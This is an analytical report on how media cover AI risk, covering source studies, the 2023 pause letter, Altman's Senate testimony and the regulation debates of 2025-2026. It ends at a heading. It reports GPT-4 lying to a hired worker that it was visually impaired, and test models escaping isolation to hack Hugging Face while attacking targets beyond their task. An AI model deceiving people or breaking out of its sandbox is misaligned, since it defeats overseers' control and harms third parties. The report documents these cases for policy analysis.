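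Part of the contrast with the earlier study comes from the choice of outlets. Yi and colleagues counted The Wall Street Journal as conservative. In the later study, about 350 of the roughly 460 right-wing articles came from the websites Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, whose preoccupation with "woke" technology may not be typical of what most conservative Americans read. Allaham and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that AI risk is becoming politicised. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in the British headlines they studied.

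In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1 percent of the harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-wing ones. The American articles show a similar difference. When left-wing outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they stressed unreliability, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets stressed the possibility that AI would annihilate humankind or escape human control.

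### Journalists' worries and readers' worries in South Korea

The social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how a danger that experts consider minor can become a major public concern. Information about the danger passes through "amplification stations", such as news media, government bodies and personal networks, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The effects then spread outwards like ripples in a pond. According to the framework, readers may worry about different things from the journalists who inform them.

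Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, tested this on Naver, South Korea's leading internet portal, where many Koreans read the news. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 of the top comments on these articles, up to ten per article, ranked by likes minus dislikes.

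The articles were mostly about business, according to software that groups texts by similarity of meaning. The largest topics were companies' adoption of AI, robots, Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and the stock market. Readers often discussed money too, but as people who might lose it. The largest group of comments was about short selling (betting that a share price will fall), which small Korean investors blame for their losses. Other comments compared iPhones with Samsung's Galaxy phones, argued about the regulation of games, or complained about cryptocurrency fraud.

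Kim and Jung then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the wording of each topic matched the definitions of 22 risks from earlier research. The score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts that the software represents in the same way. The news came closest to cybersecurity (0.576), followed by misuse, industry disruption, governance and hallucination (AI's tendency to make things up). The comments came closest to misuse (0.507), followed by industry disruption, governance, the labour market and leaks of sensitive information. The definition of "misuse" here, which mentions plagiarism and cheating, is narrower than in the six-country study.

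Readers thus appear to have worried about jobs and leaks, while journalists stressed cybersecurity and AI's errors. The evidence for this contrast, the main one in the study, is weak, because Kim and Jung treat a similarity below 0.5 as not meaningful, and the labour market scored 0.483 in the comments. Three of the five leading risks were also the same in the articles and the comments. The difference in subject matter is better evidence that the two groups had different concerns, since the articles dealt with corporate strategy and the comments with personal losses. Existential risk was not among the 22 risks, so the study has no figure for it, although one commenter wrote that ChatGPT brought *Terminator* to mind.

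Kim and Jung conclude that the news had only a limited power to amplify risks among the public. Their data cannot fully support this, because few readers write comments, the most popular comments are not a representative sample of public opinion, and nobody asked the readers who didn't comment what they had concluded. Agenda-setting could also have occurred without showing up in this comparison, because a reader may decide from the news that AI is important and then write a comment about Samsung's share price.

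### Whom journalists cite

The most detailed evidence on sources comes from Vicsek et al., who studied 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. They chose July 2021 to June 2022 because it was the year before generative AI took off. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, including the drawbacks and benefits mentioned, which of the two dominated, and what kinds of people were cited, and their agreement was high.

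Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, but Vicsek et al. call the tone cautious because grand promises were rare and articles more often described AI as falling short of earlier hopes. Just over half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, about a quarter mentioned power, regulation or oversight, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable, with benefits dominant in 58 percent of its articles, compared with 38 percent at The New York Times and 29 percent at The Washington Post.

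People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, and experts from outside companies in 134. Government officials and politicians appeared in 35, former employees in 32 and activists in only eight. Seven of those eight articles stressed costs.

Vicsek et al. also asked whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers as having a stake when the system was their own. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 46 percent of those that also cited others and 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake.

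This is a large difference, but the sources may not have caused it. Reporters call the company about a product launch and a lawyer about a wrongful arrest, so the subject can determine both the sources and the tone. Journalists could also be critical when they cited only invested people. Among such articles, 38 percent of those in The New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal. In *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), Constructive Institute researchers rated 47 percent of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies as positive, which suggests that business subjects still attracted favourable coverage three years after ChatGPT.

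Industry was also the largest group of sources in other counts. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 analysis of eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets, found that a third of sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as came from universities and six times as many as came from government. A follow-up, Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found that news mentions of leading AI academics were concentrated on a very small number of people. It also noted that more and more of these academics had ties to companies, which makes it harder to distinguish independent experts from industry ones.

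Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people quoted in The New York Times' AI coverage worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. The newspaper tended to present industry insiders as experts on what the technology could do, and outside experts as sceptics. CARMA found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage and generated the most favourable stories, yet were among the sources that audiences trusted least.

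These percentages do not form a trend, because some count sources, some count people and others count articles. They also provide little information about people whom AI has harmed. Vicsek et al. report figures for activists but none for the people activists might speak for, such as rejected mortgage applicants.

An industry source is also no longer necessarily an optimistic one. Vicsek et al. studied a period before chief executives began regularly warning the public about their own products, and an article that cites only Altman could now be about extinction. Some executives also get far more coverage than others. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which covered 12,000 articles from 2025, Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27 percent, and Amodei, whose company makes safety central to its public image, 4 percent.

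Opinion pages draw on different people. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 Swedish pieces in *Setting the AI Agenda*, company authors 15, politicians 14 and representatives of non-governmental organisations 10, while academics and company authors wrote the other four together. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term risk on their own, and no politician, non-governmental organisation or computer scientist wrote any. The writers were more often mathematicians, economists or philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces. In Sweden, at least, the warnings about extinction that reached the opinion pages came mostly from people with no AI product to sell. The researchers did not see rejected submissions, so it is unclear whether politicians were uninterested in the subject or editors turned them down.

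## Developers' requests for regulation, 2023 to 2025: what was asked, reported and answered

Between late March and the end of May 2023, prominent people in AI made three public appeals about the technology's dangers: an open letter asking for a pause, testimony before the United States Senate, and a one-sentence statement about extinction. All three texts are available, so readers can compare the requests with news reports of them.

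### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter is dated 22 March, but news organisations reported its release on 29 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance.

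The letter also contains proposals that do not depend on a pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and legal liability for harm.

The letter's request was addressed mostly to AI companies. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, and some DeepMind researchers signed it, but Altman did not. The most famous signatory, Elon Musk, had helped found OpenAI, and soon after the letter appeared the press reported that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

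All four of the early stories considered here had headlines that began with Musk's name, although more than 1,000 people had signed the call for a pause. One was the New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023). CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) had the words "out of control" in quotation marks in its headline. Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) had "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." in its headline, but the caption under Musk's photograph used the word "pause".

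The signatories had stated that they did not want to stop AI development in general, but the misunderstanding lasted. Seven weeks later Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a call for a moratorium on "any further AI development", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him.

Early reports quoted supporters and no opponents. About an hour after its first version, The New York Times added an interview with Marcus and an account of how testers had got GPT-4 to hire a person online to pass a test designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the system claimed to be visually impaired. Reuters also quoted Marcus, but *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023) gave readers one reason for caution by reporting that the Musk Foundation was among the institute's main funders.

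The signatories also disagreed about the danger. The New York Times reported that some feared the destruction of humanity, while Marcus and others worried more about disinformation and people relying on chatbots for medical or emotional advice. A headline about Musk and "profound risks" did not mention this difference.

Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a critical reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on the dangers of language models was the first work in the letter's list of references. They complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" and were dismayed by the positive press coverage. They thought the letter drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands.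 They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for what their products generate.

The four critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and proposed watermarking, which the critics endorsed in their reply. But the letter offered nothing to the workers who filter disturbing chatbot output or to artists whose work companies had taken for training.

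According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the list of signatories also included false entries for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and the institute then began verifying new signatories.

Officials' answers ranged from amusement to a promise of legislation. At a White House briefing that week, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that without an indefinite pause everyone on Earth would die. The Independent reported that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and others in the room chuckled. She answered that there was already "a comprehensive process in place" and that she had nothing else to announce. Fox News also covered her answer in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

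Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's planned AI law replied in April with their own letter. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). China Daily (2023) reported that they disagreed with some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but shared its core message that powerful AI needed political attention.

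The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". By that standard the letter did well. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, lists the European reply, a mention by three international standards organisations, a discussion in a Senate subcommittee and heavy press coverage. These are the organisers' own examples, and most of them show that the letter drew attention, which is easier than changing policy.

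The central request, for a pause, failed. Senator Cory Booker said bluntly, "Nobody's pausing." In May 2023, Altman told senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. He preferred safety standards and audits that a model would have to pass.

### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice.

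Altman's opening statement was cautious. He called regulatory intervention by governments "critical" and suggested that the United States "might consider" a mix of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. He was much more specific under questioning, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make if he were king for a day, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit compliance.

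Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, though he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

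Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up the message as "stop me before I innovate again". The Associated Press story that Fortune published also used "pleads" in its title, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), and quotes Altman's statement that people are anxious about AI and that "we are too". The word reflects how senators heard Altman, though it is strong for an executive who had said that the government "might consider" licensing.

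*ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, from the German broadcaster DW, reported the licensing proposal in neutral terms. The technology site GeekWire (2023) also emphasised the novelty, describing the testimony as a marked contrast with that of past technology leaders.

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) was sarcastic about Altman's Senate appearance, calling it a "charm offensive" meant to win light-handed legislation and plenty of room for products like ChatGPT. The transcript partly supports this reading. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, so OpenAI could have gone on selling its existing product without a licence. But the power to revoke a company's licence is hardly light-handed.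 When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether losing it could put a firm out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

The senators did not split along party lines. Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Peter Welch, a Democrat, said that Congress could not keep up with technology and that he had concluded "we absolutely have to have an agency". IBM's Montgomery exasperated Graham by opposing one. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing regulators could enforce them. Companies in the industry therefore asked for different things, although Altman's request got most of the headlines.

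Hawley objected to the agency on different grounds, saying that regulators "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus doubted that lawsuits would be quick enough.

Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He also recalled other industries that had told Congress they favoured rules, "but not those rules", and then turned out to dislike every rule. He nevertheless thought the witnesses' willingness to accept rules was genuine.

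Existential risk played a small part in the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Most of the remaining questions concerned elections, songwriters' rights, local newspapers, privacy and children's safety. Near the end, Altman said it was appropriate that the senators had spent most of the time on current risks, and asked them to spend some on future ones as well.

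### The extinction statement, May 2023

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

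The one-sentence warning contains no request that a government could grant. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted to unite people who disagreed about remedies, and told The New York Times that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The warning also came from people who had criticised the previous one, and it avoided Sam Altman's objection to that letter by not calling for a pause. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, a Fortune newsletter, Altman had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

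In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, published in The New York Times, Roose (2023) drew attention to the unusual position of the signatories, many of whom were "furiously racing" to build the technology they were warning about. He added that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause such a disaster. He mentioned sceptics who thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity but named none of them, and he interviewed only Hendrycks.

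Broadcasters used more dramatic language. Zahn (2023) opened *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, for ABC News in America, with "the threat of mass extinction". In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global*, for the Australian ABC, Vincent wrote that AI's biggest creators were "screaming in unison", although the sentence he was describing used the milder word "mitigating".

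Other coverage gave sceptics more space. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) ended with the technology columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that doomsaying served Altman's marketing strategy. Meyer quoted Bender, who said the public should worry about the real harm corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet".

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking very carefully at the statement. In November 2023 he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the sort of meeting that the members of the European Parliament had requested in April. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

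### Capture, distraction and publicity

By the summer of 2023 critics had made all three of the charges that still dominate arguments about AI companies' motives.

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz applied the charge of regulatory capture to the extinction statement. In the Los Angeles Times' summary, he compared it with the strategy of social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table" when legislators wrote the laws. Marcus had described the mechanism to the senators, saying that a burdensome rule may look like action while it keeps out "the little players", because only big companies can afford to comply.

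Altman answered this worry by telling Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Exempting small developers removes the most obvious way in which licensing protects larger companies, but it does not limit those companies' influence over the rules themselves. At the same hearing, Altman offered to send Kennedy's office the company's ideas for safety tests and to recommend people qualified to run the agency. Legislators who lack expertise have good reason to accept that kind of help.

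Data & Society, a research institute in New York, framed the distraction charge as a question of who sets the agenda. Its *AI Harms Are Already Here* argued that the public does not need the industry to choose the values that will shape AI, and that government should start with a rights-based framework such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022.

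Hendrycks replied that society must address both, and named misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks. One signatory, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had more reason than most to fear competition for attention, since he had spent decades on climate change. When Meyer asked him about this, McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time. The senators were not distracted on 16 May, but a hearing is only one forum. Experiments would be needed to test whether warnings about extinction reduce ordinary readers' concern about other harms.

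As for publicity, Meyer argued that the extinction statement made the technology sound powerful "while avoiding any concrete actions" that could limit the AI leaders' options. The statement did avoid concrete actions, but Altman had proposed one two weeks earlier, a licence that the government could revoke. Hendrycks said the statement was a "coming-out" for executives who had already expressed such fears in private. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely, so he at least was not advertising an employer's product.

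Marcus also vouched for Altman's sincerity, although he had told the senators that the technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He said that Altman's fears were physically apparent from the next chair in a way that television did not convey. But he was clear that sincerity was not enough. OpenAI's original mission had drifted under commercial pressure, he said, and other people could buy a well-meaning company and do what they liked with it.

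### Promises and a closed forum, July to September 2023

Altman had asked for an agency, mandatory tests and audits. The Biden administration's first large response was a set of voluntary safety commitments that were not legally enforceable. The White House announced on 21 July 2023 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight of them. The companies would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased models from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limitations, research risks such as bias, and apply AI to major social problems.

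Testing and outside review came directly from Altman's proposal, but the commitments included neither the agency nor the power to stop a release. Each company would decide which tests to run and what counted as passing. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so companies made few concessions about existing products. According to the document, the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden said new laws would also be needed.

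Critics of the extinction statement were also dissatisfied with the voluntary safeguards. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that the safeguards came out of closed-door talks with corporations and were not enough. The companies could reply that they had accepted obligations that no law imposed. Eight more firms, including IBM and Nvidia, made the commitments in September. A company that broke a public promise might face a complaint that it had deceived consumers, but no company was required to make the promise.

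On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates attended, together with union leaders, civil rights advocates, researchers and more than 60 senators. The meeting was closed to the press and the public. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that every person had raised a hand.

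The question was so broad that the unanimous answer meant little. Zuckerberg, whose company publishes models for anyone to download, and Altman, who had proposed licences, could both raise a hand for "a role" without saying which rule they would accept. The show of hands also made an excellent news story. As he left, Musk talked about the need for a referee and about risks to civilisation.

Hawley, who had welcomed Altman's public testimony, refused to attend the forum. He asked why the Senate would invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise it and then close the meeting to the public. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren also attacked the secrecy. The public could read Blumenthal's doubts and Altman's answers from the May hearing, but it learned about the forum mostly from the participants' own summaries.

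In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy "roadmap" based on the nine forums. Its most concrete recommendation was to spend at least 32 billion dollars a year on AI innovation outside defence. It mostly left regulation to the Senate's committees, which had already been holding hearings.

### The turn in 2025

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Trump was president and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. The Commerce Committee titled its hearing "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

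The question was leading, and it described European law poorly. That law imposes various duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get government approval before release. Still, the answer is hard to reconcile with 2023, when Altman put licensing first on his list, because a licence to release a model is an approval before release.

In 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a single, light-touch federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state regulations. When Senator Brian Schatz asked about self-regulation, Altman replied that some policy was good, but that he had grown more afraid of it going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

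This fear also appears in the 2023 transcript. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". This caveat to the request later became the main argument against it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had surprised American investors with a capable and cheap model in January 2025, and the new administration was openly hostile to regulation.

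Given these circumstances, the change could be read as a sincere response to competition, as deference to the party in power, or as evidence that the earlier request was for show. Public statements cannot settle which explanation is right, but they do establish that Altman's 2023 position was not a lasting commitment.

Anthropic continued to ask for binding rules, which exposed it to accusations of regulatory capture from inside the government. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter, Import AI. He compared people to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child usually turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that people who look closely at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He thought the companies should listen more to the public's worries and that people should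 press them to release more data about AI's effects, though the essay did not propose licensing.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark said the attack perplexed him.

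Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October. He listed Anthropic's areas of agreement with the Trump administration, including a defence contract worth up to 200 million dollars, and said that the company preferred one national standard to differing state laws. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no commercial sense. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below 500 million dollars from its main requirements.

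This is a good answer to the claim that the law would directly crush small competitors, but it is weaker against the broader suspicion, because a rule can also help an incumbent by giving it influence over regulators or making its rivals' products look unsafe. Sacks offered no evidence that Clark's fear was a strategy. Clark's essay did not ask for anything that would obviously have enriched Anthropic, and a firm seeking favour with regulators in Washington in 2025 would have been unwise to annoy Sacks.

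The critics had also changed. In 2023 the people who accused AI executives of fearmongering were mostly researchers like Gebru and Bender, who wanted stricter regulation of present harms. Sacks later used the same word to oppose regulation. Journalists who report "critics say the company is spreading fear" without saying what those critics want leave out the most useful information.

### Promises and law at the end of 2025

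The table compares requests from the spring of 2023 with what existed by the end of 2025. All but the last came from the pause letter or Altman's testimony. The last came from the four researchers who replied to the letter.

| Request in 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training the largest models | No leading laboratory had announced one in response |
| Federal agency that licenses powerful models | No such agency or licence, and Altman now opposed approval before release |
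| Safety tests before release | Company promises in the United States; a legal duty in the EU for the most powerful models |
| Independent audits | No general duty in federal law |
| International body on the model of the nuclear agency | Summits and declarations, with no power to inspect |
| Disclosure of training data | A public summary compulsory for new general-purpose models in the EU |

The United States produced many promises about AI but little law. In October 2023 Biden went beyond the voluntary commitments with an executive order that required developers to tell the government about the training and safety tests of very powerful models. It identified those models by computing power, the measure that Altman had called the easiest. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no statute replaced it. Congress's most notable AI law of the period, the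 Take It Down Act of May 2025, concerns the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. None of the three appeals of 2023 had specifically mentioned this present harm.

The states did more. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Neither law requires developers to get a licence. The companies' conduct while legislators were drafting such laws is a better test of their requests than their statements in hearings.

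Binding rules went furthest in the EU, where duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until a year later. The developers' warnings were only part of the reason. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and the Parliament would have had to decide how to treat chatbots in any case. But the April 2023 letter from 12 members of the Parliament is direct evidence that the pause letter helped to push foundation models up their agenda, even though they found it alarmist.

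In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Two years earlier, developers had asked the federal government to license the most powerful models. Now it was preparing to sue states that had only required companies to publish their safety plans.

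## Developers' requests for regulation in 2026: what was asked, reported and answered

A year after Altman told senators that government approval before release would be "disastrous", OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress to make safety tests compulsory for the most powerful AI models. They disagreed about what should happen when a model did badly on the tests.

### June: a test with a veto and a test without one

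OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup*, the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

California, New York and Illinois had worked out similar rules for the most serious AI risks. OpenAI wanted Congress to make their common requirements national and then preempt the states, blocking them from regulating the same risks. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents, protect the files that contain their trained models, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements,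 would eventually have to evaluate the most capable ones before release.

Companies would have to take the test, but CAISI could recommend changes without being able to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The proposal still goes beyond the promises of 2023, because refusing the test would be illegal and OpenAI wanted developers to disclose the findings. It falls well short of the licence that Altman had proposed to the Senate, which an agency could have taken away.

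The same month, Amodei asked for the missing government veto over model releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A government agency, or private testers authorised and inspected by the government, would test any AI model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

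Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had not asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore backed state laws that only require developers to disclose what they do. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts, removed that uncertainty. He estimated that the government action then under way was at least a year behind the technology, which suggests that waiting for evidence delayed the response.

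The veto would have belonged to an administration whose AI adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier, which counts against the idea that the company was courting a friendly regulator. Amodei seems to have seen the danger of giving the administration this power, since he wanted to limit it to the four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism.

### July: one sentence from 1,171 employees

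On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The employees argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that society might need "the option to buy time".

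The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they proposed no rule for companies. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, nevertheless opened by telling CNN's readers that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace", and gave the actual request in the next paragraph. Stan (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, had a more accurate headline, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The blogger thezvi, who supported the letter, complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening. CNN made its mistake because "slowdown" is a more exciting word than "tools", just as "ban" was more exciting than "pause" in 2023, and not out of hostility.

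The word "employees" is also a little misleading, because the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, as Metz and Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements in support. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

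An incident the week before explains much of the attention the letter received. OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN and Bloomberg both reported the letter in that context, so their readers saw an abstract request about governance alongside a concrete story about AI models escaping.

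### September: the essay and its supporters

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself and gave two reasons. First, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He described the agents as a devoted collective whose members attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group, and he feared what a more capable swarm with the same tendencies would do.

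His plan had three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.

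Anthropic committed to the first step, which Amodei called on governments to require of other developers, and everything else was a proposal. Looking back, he also rejected the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous AI, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

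Other executives endorsed the essay within hours. Altman agreed about pacing and was the only one of the three to make a commitment that could later be checked, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), and reminded his followers that he had long been sounding the alarm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Hassabis thought the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

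News reports linked Amodei's essay to a resignation. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit and written on X that AI's builders sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The New York Times mentioned a departing employee in the first sentence of its report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, by Anderson Morris for the British broadcaster LBC, mentioned Coxon. Amodei's stated reasons were self-improving AI and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but the resignation gave journalists a personal story and made it easy to assume that he was answering Coxon.

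In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. This objection is stronger than an accusation of bad faith because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. However, it applies much less to evaluators whom a law would place in every company than to limits that the companies would negotiate among themselves.

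### The White House accord
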